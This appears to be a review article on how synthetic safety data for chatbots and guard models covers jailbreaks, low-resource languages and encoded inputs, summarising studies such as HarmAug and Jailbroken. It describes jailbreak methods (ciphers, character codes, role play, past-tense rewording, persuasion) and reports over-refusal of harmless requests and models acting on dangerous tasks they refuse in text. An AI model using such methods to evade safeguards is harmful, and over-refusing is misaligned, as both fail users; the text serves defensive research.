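# How well generated safety data covers jailbreaks, low-resource languages and encoded inputs

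## How safety data is generated at scale and what coverage means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast quantities of text, some of which could help a person do harm. Developers therefore train the models further on harmful requests paired with the behaviour they want, usually a refusal. Many also run a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the requests going into the chatbot or the answers coming out. Safety data consists of the examples used to train a model to refuse harmful requests, or to label requests or answers as harmful.

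Safety data is hard to collect because the people who write and label it have to read unpleasant material, and real conversations contain private information. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024) lists easing both problems among the benefits of synthetic data. Bad answers for training new detectors have also become scarce because well-trained models now misbehave so rarely, as *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

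Safety data is usually scaled up through synthetic amplification, in which a language model turns a small set of examples or rules into a much larger training set. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model, expanded 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories into 1,259,451 records. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 to train a classifier, filtered 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text with it, and generated another 100 billion tokens of safety data by rewriting harmful web pages.

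A safety dataset's coverage is the share of harmful input types seen in use that the trained model handles safely. Developers can't predict from the dataset's size alone how the model will respond to requests unlike the training examples. A user may disguise a request to get an answer the model was trained to refuse (a jailbreak), write it in a language with little training text (a low-resource language), or put it in a cipher or other notation that a capable model can still read (an encoded input).

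### From seeds to student

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pipeline, built to train a guard model small enough for a phone. The team randomly drew a few harmful prompts, called seeds, from an existing labelled dataset. A generator model used the seeds to write a new prompt, and the team repeated this many thousands of times. Two other models answered each new prompt, one with a refusal and one with a harmful reply. Llama Guard 3 served as the teacher, the model whose judgements become the training labels. It scored each prompt and answer for harmfulness, and the team labelled every pair scoring above 0.5 as harmful. They then trained the student, a guard model about a twentieth of the teacher's size, to reproduce those labels.

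Other developers start from rules. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind IBM's models of that name wrote out four broad categories of harm, 13 subcategories and a layer of specific topics below them. The generator received one topic with its description and returned five requests at a time. A second pass disguised these plain requests using 24 kinds of rewriting. The team also generated harmless prompts that sound alarming, so that the model being trained would not learn to react to words alone. Three models answered the prompts, and human annotators labelled about 2,000 of the resulting prompt-answer pairs.

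Most pipelines filter generated data before training the student model. In *SingGuard-NSFA*, the SingGuard Team (2026) at Ant Group used 74 open models across four stages: generating prompts without seeds, generating more from seeds, translating them and verifying the labels. Verification removes mistakes, but it can also remove the examples that matter most. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety for Whom?* when they trained an assistant to refuse requests for political manipulation. Their model wrote its own refusals under an added instruction, and a guard model accepted or rejected each one. After a single attempt, 8,009 prompts, 19.88% of the pool, had no acceptable refusal. The standard recipe would have silently dropped these prompts, though they may well be the hardest in the set. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced that number to 79.

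The student in that study was an assistant, the model that answers users, whereas the HarmAug and Granite students were guard models. An assistant learns from whole refusals and has to produce one at the right moment. It may understand an encoded request and answer it anyway, a failure called mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. A guard model only has to output a label or a score, and developers can adjust the score at which it blocks without retraining it. But guard models are often kept small for speed, so a guard may fail to read a language or cipher that the larger assistant it protects can read.

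### Why generated prompts resemble one another

Some of the sameness comes from the seed examples. A generator given five examples tends to produce a sixth of the same type, and the seeds may already be near copies of each other. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured this duplication in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts that other datasets have used as seeds. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts had no close match elsewhere in the set, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of school mathematics problems of the same size. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that no threshold is standard, but the difference is large. HarmBench, a newer set, had far fewer duplicates, at 16%.

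Generators also favour likely wordings, because a language model writes by choosing probable continuations. Training it to be a helpful assistant narrows the choice further. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports one explanation, "typicality bias": human annotators prefer familiar text, and models that learn from their ratings drift towards stereotypes. Asking for more samples does not solve this, because such models keep returning to a small set of familiar outputs, according to *PRISM* (2026). *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how a generator working in separate batches, with no memory of earlier ones, returns to its most probable ideas over hundreds of batches. Raising the randomness of word choice varies the phrasing more than the idea.

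Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Generative Data Refinement*. They had a Gemini model write 100,000 short conversations from a prompt and compared a sample of 10,000 with real exchanges from the message board 4chan. The average overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of texts was about three times as high in the generated set (0.012 against 0.0037), and a map of the texts by meaning showed several dense clusters. When the same model rewrote the real posts one by one to remove abuse, the overlap was almost unchanged at 0.0038. A rewritten post keeps the oddities of its original, which favours pipelines that start with real material. The comparison is imperfect because 4chan is not typical of human conversation.

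Safety data is particularly hard to generate because the generator has usually had safety training too. When Lee and colleagues asked their generator plainly for harmful prompts, it complied in only 13% of 10,000 attempts. A developer who keeps whatever prompts the generator does produce will probably get milder, more generic ones, although the study did not test this.

Coverage also depends on how the generation prompt is worded. Developers commonly ask for "harmful requests", or for requests that a model should refuse, and such abstract instructions tend to produce textbook examples. Golchin and Wetter found public safety datasets full of openly incriminating phrases that real attackers rarely use, and *HaloGuard 1.0* likewise describes freely generated prompts as clean and uniform in style. Padhi and colleagues tried to counter this by naming a specific topic and asking for realistic detail.

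How much of this is unavoidable is still disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a prominent claim that language models all write alike. They found that much of the measured sameness arises because the texts answer the same prompt, though some remained after they accounted for this, and that better prompting reliably raised diversity. Mixing generators also seems to help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that drawing synthetic data from several source models reduces the narrowing in the models trained on it.

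### Number, diversity and coverage

A large dataset may lack variety, and even a varied one may not protect against every risk.

The number of examples is the simplest measure of coverage and the least informative. In HarmAug, adding prompts helped less as the set grew from 20,000 to 100,000, which Lee and colleagues attribute to possible redundancy. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, counts its 63 original tasks separately from the generated ones because two generated requests may test the same decision in different settings.

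The clearest figures come from *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It compares two base models trained on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak with the same models trained on a random 2,400 of them. A Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers at an average rate of 17.7% across six tests after training on the small sample, and 10.8% after training on the full set. For a Qwen3.5 model the rates were 10.2% and 10.1%, so about a hundred times more data made almost no difference.

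Li and colleagues then built their own set of 2,400 examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find features connected with harm, and picked prompts that together activated as many of those features as possible. Half the set consisted of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Models trained on it scored higher than models trained on the full WildJailbreak set on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, by 82.3 to 79.4 for Llama and 87.1 to 79.7 for Qwen. Llama gave fewer harmful answers when trained on all 19,000 examples in the pool that the harmful prompts came from (2.0%, against 4.4% with the selected set), but it also refused more of the harmless test prompts (about half, against 28%).

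Diversity describes how different the examples are from one another. Researchers measure it by counting shared word sequences, or by turning each text into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together) and then averaging the distances or counting clusters. HarmAug looks successful by the last measure, because the number of clusters rose from 65 to 332. Diversity matters for training, within limits. Deshpande and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to produce bad answers (toxic, flattering or untrue ones) and used them to train detectors. Only 41 of 136 settings gave a better detector than ordinary prompting did, and the good settings produced answers that were on target, coherent and varied at the same time.

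None of these measures accounts for the kinds of input a student model will receive. A thousand English questions on a thousand harmful topics would spread widely across the embedding map but include nothing in cipher or Zulu. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise points out that greater distance between the embeddings of generated attacks need not mean a wider range of attack styles or risks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *AutoPI* that surface edits can even increase the distance without changing the attack.

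Coverage is a property of the trained student, and a developer can establish it only by testing each kind of input separately. Damianakis and Psounis, who study instructions hidden in the documents that AI agents read, cite an experiment in which developers added to the training data generated attacks built around two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks absent from training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite work on jailbreaks in which a wider range of attack skills in the training data improved resistance to unseen attacks, with the size of the training set held fixed.

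### The average and the worst case

Suppose harmful requests come in n kinds. Let qₖ be the share of harmful requests that belong to kind k, and eₖ the student's miss rate on that kind, meaning the share that an assistant answers or a guard model lets through. The average miss rate is

A = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ

and the worst case is W, the largest of the eₖ.

The figures below are invented to show how the two can part company.

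| Kind of request | Share qₖ | Miss rate before amplification | Miss rate after | Contribution to A before | Contribution to A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 90% | 5% | 1% | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Disguised | 8% | 40% | 38% | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Encoded or low-resource | 2% | 90% | 90% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| All kinds | 100% | | | 9.5% | 5.7% |

Amplification removes about two fifths of all misses, but nearly all of that gain is in plain English, where the student model was already good. The worst case stays at 90%. If "behaves safely" means missing fewer than one request in ten, coverage is still one kind of request out of three.

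The shares in the table describe users who are not wording their requests to get past the student. A determined attacker can try one kind of request after another until something works. If encoded and low-resource requests rose tenfold, from 2% to 20% of the total, at the expense of plain English, the improved student's average miss rate would be 21.8%, more than double the figure before amplification. Generating more data from the old seeds offers no protection against such a shift because, as Johansson and colleagues observe, scaling up a dataset does not capture later changes in the real world.

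*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that when an adversary can pick any mixture of groups, the worst average loss equals the loss on the single worst group. The average loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

Finding a model's weakest point takes deliberate effort. Damianakis and Psounis quote results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an attacker free to adapt over 150 attempts in 60% of test scenarios. It withstood an attacker confined to one kind of attack in only 36%. The freer attacker had evidently not fully exploited the weakest point, so even a strong general test can overstate safety.

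### How studies score a student

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It depends on how many attempts the attacker has, so two rates are comparable only at the same number of attempts. The nearest equivalent for a guard model alone is the miss rate, but the two differ because the assistant behind the guard may still refuse a request that the guard lets through.

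A student that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the student refuses or blocks. In one configuration, López-Ávila and colleagues cut the average rate of unsafe answers on three public tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a collection of safe questions with dangerous-sounding words.

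F1 is the common summary score for guard models. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags), so it stays low if either one is low. A guard that catches 90 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones has a recall of 90%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of about 82%. Li and colleagues also call their combined score F1, but they replace precision with one minus the over-refusal rate, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for guard models.

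F1 measures a guard's performance at one blocking threshold, while AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes it across all thresholds. The curve shows how precision changes as the guard catches more of the harmful items, and the area reaches 1 when every harmful item scores above every harmless one. A guard that scored items at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test, so the same AUPRC can be impressive on one dataset and poor on another.

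The source of the test items matters as much as the formula. All four SingGuard models reach an F1 of at least 94% on tests that the SingGuard Team built with its own pipeline, using fresh templates and removing near copies of the training examples. The largest model scores 91.29% on 3,435 items adapted from five public datasets. The drop is modest, but both tests pool 133 languages. A guard could fail completely in several of the rarest without changing either score much.

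## Why safety training reaches less far than a model's abilities

A student model can do well on average and still fail on most encoded or low-resource requests. The standard explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper studied OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and traced jailbreaks to two failures of training: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

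### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing very unlikely text. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not fix this, because the conflict lies in the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, penalized the model for drifting too far from the original text predictor, so even during safety training the model was trading safety against staying close to that predictor.

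Mismatched generalization arises because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns foreign languages, computer code and common encodings from an enormous and varied body of text. Safety training uses a much smaller and narrower dataset, which may contain no examples of refusing a request written in an unusual form.

The team tested these ideas by trying 30 prompting methods on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Asked plainly, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 to none. The main attack using a standard computer encoding raised those rates to 34% and 38%, though simpler versions of it reached 16% at most. The best combinations of techniques reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. An unfamiliar input format explains only part of that success, since the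 strongest attacks exploited both failures at once.

The larger test set in the study was itself synthetic. GPT-4 wrote 500 harmful prompts, 20 at a time, with the original 32 as examples. Although the instructions asked for variety, about a third were near-duplicates, and removing them left 338. The team then dropped every prompt that either GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked plainly, which left 317. The best attacks succeeded on 93% of these for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude, similar to the rates on the original set. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 had modelled the new prompts on the old ones. Because both models refused all 317 prompts when asked plainly, the results show how often attacks overcome a working refusal, but show little about how the models treat harmful requests in general.

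Neither company had published its safety data, so the researchers could only infer that it lacked encoded requests. They acknowledged that their evidence for the explanation was indirect.

### Weak assistants and weak guards

A model has to understand an encoded request before it can answer it. Under the main encoded attack, 91% of replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model in the same study, were unclear, meaning that they were off topic or showed that it had not understood. Only 3% were harmful, the same rate as for plain requests. The stronger models had the same problem with a simple letter-substitution cipher, which led to unclear replies 62% of the time for GPT-4 and 91% of the time for Claude.

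An assistant that can't read an encoding is unlikely to comply with harmful requests written in it. This doesn't protect it from attacks it can read, and some role-play attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 97% of the time. The protection also disappears when a more capable model replaces the weak one. A developer who tests safety data only on a small student model may see encoded requests fail, then see them succeed against a larger student trained on the same data.

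A guard model that cannot read a harmful request is dangerous because the assistant behind it may still read the request and answer. An encoded answer can get past the guard in the same way. A guard's safety therefore depends on how its abilities compare with those of the assistant it protects, and a guard small enough for a phone, like the one Lee and colleagues trained, may be far less capable. Blocking everything the guard cannot read would stop these requests and answers, but it would also block harmless messages in unfamiliar languages.

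Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. They extended it to human reviewers, because they too may struggle to judge disguised text without help. But a guard model as large as the assistant would be slower than a small one.

Another option is to detect harmful prompts from the assistant's own internal activity. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that separate guards have no access to this activity. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built such a detector in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They recorded a model's internal state as it read 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, averaged each group, and classified new prompts by which average they were closer to. Among persuasive rewordings that had already succeeded against a Qwen2 model, the detector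 caught 75%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Llama Guard 3 did better on ready-made jailbreak templates, catching 91.4% to the detector's 53.5%. None of the three kinds of jailbreak tested was encoded, so it remains unclear how much this approach would help with encoded inputs, where separate guards are weakest.

### Adding the missing examples

If the failures come from gaps in the training data, adding examples of what is missing should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested this by changing the tense of requests, which is far simpler than using a cipher. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of 100 direct requests. With the requests reworded, this rose to 57% after one attempt at each request and 88% when up to 20 were allowed. The reworded requests were in ordinary English, so refusals can fail even on requests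 close to the typical training example.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. They used a language model to produce 394 reworded versions of 50 of the 100 requests, and paired each version with the same short refusal. They mixed these refusals with ordinary conversations in four proportions. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

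| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Attack success rate, reworded requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred generated examples closed the gap, but the model also began refusing about a fifth of the harmless requests. Raising the share of refusals in the training data above 5% made the model no safer and made it refuse many more harmless requests. Every mixture contained the same number of refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 900 at the 30% share to about 19,300 at the 2% share. The ordinary conversations seem to have kept the model usable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off further.

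The model had already seen the type of rewording used in the test, though the requests themselves were new. The experiment therefore shows that developers can close a gap they have already found, but not whether the model would resist a different rewording. Results for Claude v1.3 give reason to doubt that it would. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, resisted nearly every role-play attack and even refused a harmless question in that format. Yet for every one of the 32 prompts, at least one other method still worked. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, likewise found that tuning a Llama model on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts of three types did not protect it against most other types.

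Guards can have the same weakness. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, came with filters that checked incoming requests. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the filters blocked 78% of direct requests on average, but only 27% of the reworded ones.

It is hard to predict which changes in a request's form will weaken a model's refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast their result on tense with studies in which refusals learned in English carried over to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly across languages but has to represent different tenses differently. This hypothesis probably holds best for languages the model knows well, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses languages uncommon in the training data as its example of safeguards that fail to generalize. *aiXamine* (2026), which scores models on many categories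 of safety test, reports an average difference of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories of jailbreak. It compares the pattern to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones.

### Knowledge that the student fails to use

A rival explanation puts less weight on inputs missing from the training data. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that a student model already has enough knowledge from pretraining to recognize an unfamiliar request as harmful, but that training on short refusals does not teach it to use that knowledge. They propose a remedy called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines.

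They trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using GPT-4o as the teacher. The small training set paired 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 harmless requests with helpful answers. The large one had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests. The familiar test used 200 plainly worded harmful requests. The unfamiliar tests used popular jailbreaks collected from the web, role play about ciphers in readable text, the change of tense described above, and persuasive rewordings. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was harmful.

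The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Plain" students were trained on short refusals, and "reasoned" students were trained on the answers used in the proposed remedy.

| Test | 8B, plain, small set | 8B, plain, large set | 8B, reasoned, large set | 70B, plain, small set | 70B, plain, large set | 70B, reasoned, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 11 | 1.5 | 0 |
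| Web jailbreaks | 31.5 | 45.5 | 4 | 55 | 70 | 4 |
| Cipher role play | 50 | 58 | 0 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Change of tense | 66 | 50 | 17 | 69 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 84 | 92 | 44 | 86 | 72 | 38 |

The larger set of plain refusals improved both students on familiar requests. On the four unfamiliar tests, it made the 8B student worse on three and the 70B student worse on one. Part of the damage may come from the mixture, because harmful requests made up 24% of the small set and only 14% of the large one. The persuasion test also had only 50 items, so the 8B student's rise from 84% to 92% amounts to four requests. Even so, adding thousands of plain refusals did not reliably protect the students against unfamiliar requests.

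Wang and colleagues also tested whether the students could do better when given more than one attempt. Normally a student gives one answer, choosing the most probable word at each step. In this test it gave many answers with some randomness, and an attack succeeded only if none of them was safe. With 64 answers per request, the success rate against the 8B student fell from 45.5% to 5% on web jailbreaks, from 58% to 16.5% on cipher role play, from 50% to 20% on the change of tense, and from 92% to 32% on persuasion. The researchers took this as a sign that the student had the relevant knowledge but used it inconsistently.

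That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A student that refused a request only 5% of the time, more or less by chance, would have about a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). Random sampling can also produce a muddled answer that the judge marks as safe. The relaxed test shows that the student can produce a safe answer, but not that it recognizes the harm. It also reverses the situation in a real attack, where the attacker can try many times and needs only one harmful answer.

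The team gave a theoretical reason for the failure as well, borrowing a result about models that learn from one kind of data and face another. In its informal version,

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d + λ

where ε_test is the error on the unfamiliar requests, ε_train is the error on the training kind, d measures how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds lie, and λ is an error that no amount of training removes. More examples of the same kind lower ε_train, which was already small here, and may leave d as large as before. A plot of the student's internal activity fits this account. Plain harmful requests formed a group of their own, while the unfamiliar attacks lay among harmless requests. The team judged d by eye from such plots, so the formula illustrates the argument without testing it.

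They blame short refusals for the large d. A student can take a shortcut and learn to apologize whenever a request resembles the harmful ones in its training data, without understanding why those requests were harmful. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They trained a Llama model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a response written for each prompt. The model learned both fixed texts almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also used them on new harmful prompts, so learning to refuse looked much like learning to repeat any other sentence. Because the study is about how easily later training erases refusals, it supports the idea of a shortcut but doesn't show that the shortcut causes jailbreaks.

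Safety Reasoning with Guidelines replaces the short refusals with worked reasoning. GPT-4o receives a harmful request and written guidelines that tell it to reason in steps, review its reasoning, and score how safe that reasoning is. Before answering, it must check the lowest score and refuse if that score calls for it. One model then checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The method discards examples that fail either check and removes the guidelines before training, so that the trained model learns to reason this way without them. Users see the final answer but not the reasoning.

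Averaged over the four unfamiliar tests, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 16% for the 8B student and from 69% to 15% for the 70B student. The students remained weakest against persuasion. In a further test, another language model kept revising each attack. These attacks succeeded for 68% of requests to the 8B student and 58% to the 70B student, compared with 96% and 94% after training on plain refusals. Adding one more guideline at the time of use cut the reasoning students' rates to 14% and 4%, but that guideline targeted a weakness the researchers had noticed in the same test.

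Training on reasoned answers was also less effective than two methods that alter a model's internal representations during training. On a Llama 3 model, persuasion attacks still succeeded 26% of the time after training on reasoned answers, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two methods. Student models trained on reasoning did slightly better on average in coding, mathematics and tool use than those trained on plain refusals. These tasks do not measure over-refusal, which was the main drawback in the fine-tuning experiment on tense.

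### Evidence that separates the two explanations

What developers should generate depends on which of these explanations is right. If students fail because their data lacks unusual requests, developers need to generate some, but if students fail to apply what they have learned, better answers to ordinary requests may be enough.

The fine-tuning result on tense cannot show whether new examples supply missing knowledge or prompt the student to use knowledge it already had. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is more informative because both groups of students trained on the same harmful requests and only the answers differed. The reasoned answers were enough to prevent most of the unfamiliar attacks, so a lack of unusual requests cannot be the whole explanation. However, those answers were also longer and came from a stronger model, GPT-4o, so the students may have learned something new from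 it as well.

A model that can reason about safety may still answer a request that it recognizes as potentially harmful. OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained harmful answers from o1-mini for 84% of requests and from o1-preview for 78%, again with 20 reworded attempts. In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway. The answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models.

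Measurements inside models suggest that jailbreaks succeed for different reasons depending on the kind of attack. Zhao and colleagues found separate internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models classify harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal mostly produced refusals without changing that classification. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in a Llama model during successful jailbreaks. When the attack asked the model to play a persona, the harmfulness signal stayed strong but the refusal signal dropped, as expected if the model detected the harm but did not act on it. When the attack disguised the request as computer code, both signals were low, much as they would be for a harmless prompt.

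Code is the closest of these cases to an encoded input, and here the coverage explanation fits better, because the model did not detect the harm while reading. The harmfulness signal did rise as the model wrote its answer, although less than for the other attacks. Chua and colleagues trained models to link the two signals both while reading and while answering, which cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level. A guard that checks answers may also benefit from the evidence of harm that appears during answering, if it can read the answer. Chua and colleagues did not measure low-resource languages, where recognition might fail for different reasons.

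Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer to new tasks than other behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares students that imitated safe teachers with students that imitated unsafe ones, in simulated drone flight and in language-model agents doing office work. Both groups learned the training tasks about equally well, with error rates of 1.38% (safe) and 1.00% (unsafe) for the language models. On new tasks, the students of safe teachers were considerably worse at imitating their teachers than the students of unsafe teachers were. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that safety will extend to new situations.

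The gap between ability and safety persists in late-2026 models. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models dangerous tasks, first as text requests and then through controls for a simulated robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests and between 18% and 25% of the tasks when they controlled the robot. Three of the tasks involved everyday objects that become dangerous in combination, such as a pressurized can and a hot burner. The models refused 172 of 210 text requests to plan these three tasks as a robot, but they never refused when they controlled the robot's arms with the same list of objects in the prompt.

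On a real robot, some models failed at perception and misidentified objects. In other trials they identified the object correctly and carried on with the task. In the 174 runs where a model put a can on a burner, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these dangers when asked in text. Each task had only one wording and the samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but knowledge that led the models to refuse in text did not lead them to refuse when controlling the robot.

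## HarmAug: a small guard model trained on 100,000 generated instructions

HarmAug directly measures how data volume affects a guard model. Lee and colleagues added 100,000 generated instructions to an ordinary safety dataset and compared guards trained with and without them. They then tested the guard trained with the generated instructions on encoded requests, which they had never asked the generator to write.

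### How the student learns from its teacher

The seeds came from the training portion of WildGuardMix, a public collection of requests and answers labelled as harmful or harmless. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters generated the instructions, though the team had to get it to comply.

HarmAug used each instruction three times, with a refusal, with a harmful answer and with no answer. The version with no answer prepares the guard to judge a request before the assistant has replied. The teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, labelled all three versions. The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 435 million parameters. It needs about an eighth of the teacher's memory and a quarter of its time per token.

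Training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs is called distillation. For each example, the student tries to minimize the loss

L = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · BCE(c, q)

where p is the teacher's probability that the example is harmful, q is the student's, and c is the label in the dataset (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's, and it is zero when they agree. The second term, binary cross-entropy, equals −log q for a harmful example and −log(1 − q) for a harmless one, so it becomes large when the student is confidently wrong. Lee and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight (λ = 0.5).

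HarmAug got its best results by rounding the teacher's probability p to 0 or 1. The first term then also becomes a cross-entropy, measured against the teacher's rounded output. The student therefore learns from both the dataset's label and the teacher on a WildGuardMix example, but only from the teacher on a generated example, because the teacher also supplies the label c.

The teacher will mislabel any type of harmful request it fails to recognize, which leaves a gap in the generated data's coverage. If a developer generated encoded harmful requests that the teacher could not decode, the teacher would probably label them harmless, and the student would learn to let them through. It would be safer to label each request in plain text and encode it afterwards.

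### What the generated instructions improved

The table gives the scores of the student trained on WildGuardMix alone and with the generated instructions added, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | F1 without | F1 with | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.709 | 0.724 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
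| WildGuardMix | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

Average F1 rose by about 0.008, hardly more than the usual variation between training runs. Average AUPRC rose by 0.040, several times that variation. The student became better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its decisions at a single threshold barely changed.

Nearly all the improvement was on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. The changes on HarmBench and WildGuardMix were all small enough to be due to chance. There was less room to improve on WildGuardMix because its test items resemble data that both students were trained on. The formats also differ, as OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat contain only requests, while HarmBench and WildGuardMix pair each request with an answer.

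That difference suggests that the examples without answers accounted for much of the improvement, and a further experiment supports this. When Lee and colleagues removed those examples, the average AUPRC fell to 0.763, below the 0.796 of the student trained on no generated data. The remaining generated pairs, about 200,000, had made the student worse on average, and they lacked the format, a prompt without an answer, that half the tests used.

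Swapping synonyms and inserting, moving or deleting words in the existing requests takes much less compute than generating new ones, and it achieved half the gain in AUPRC. It raised the average to 0.816, although it lowered F1 slightly. The student outscored its teacher, whose average AUPRC was about 0.77, even without generated data, presumably because it had learned from WildGuardMix's own labels.

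The rise from 65 to 332 clusters may overstate how much variety the generated requests added, because the clustering method looks for dense groups of similar texts and can count a batch of near copies as a new cluster. The sample requests that Lee and colleagues print are all in plain English, and several end by explaining why the request is harmful, which a real user is unlikely to do. The shrinking gains between 20,000 and 100,000 instructions also suggest repetition.

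### The encoded test

The teacher and student guards both did well on several well-known kinds of jailbreak, including wording found by automated search and requests rewritten by another language model. Lee and colleagues then tested them on 25 pairs of harmful requests and answers from CipherChat, a jailbreak dataset, with the text written as numeric character codes. Both guards scored below 0.5 in AUPRC, whereas the student had averaged 0.836 on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues don't report what share of the test items were harmful, so it is unclear how close the scores below 0.5 are to guessing.

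They then trained both guards for another 200 steps on a mixture of the encoded pairs and WildGuardMix, which they included to preserve what the guards had already learned. The student's score rose above 0.9 on the encoded test and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3 still performed poorly on the encoded text.

After training on the generated instructions, the student still could not detect encoded requests, because the instructions added harmful topics and phrasings only in readable English. Training on encoded pairs changed the score, even though the generated instructions outnumbered them by 4,000 to one.

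The student's failure before the extra training is better established than its success afterward. Lee and colleagues held out part of WildGuardMix for testing but don't mention holding out any encoded pairs. If they tested the student on the pairs it had trained on, it may have memorized them, since each would have come up dozens of times in 200 steps. They also don't mention any harmless encoded requests, so the student may have learned to flag anything written in character codes. Either explanation is more plausible than the student learning to read the code from 25 examples.

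The team did not run an unaugmented student through the same test, so it is unknown whether the 100,000 instructions helped the student adapt to encoded text, made it harder or had no effect.

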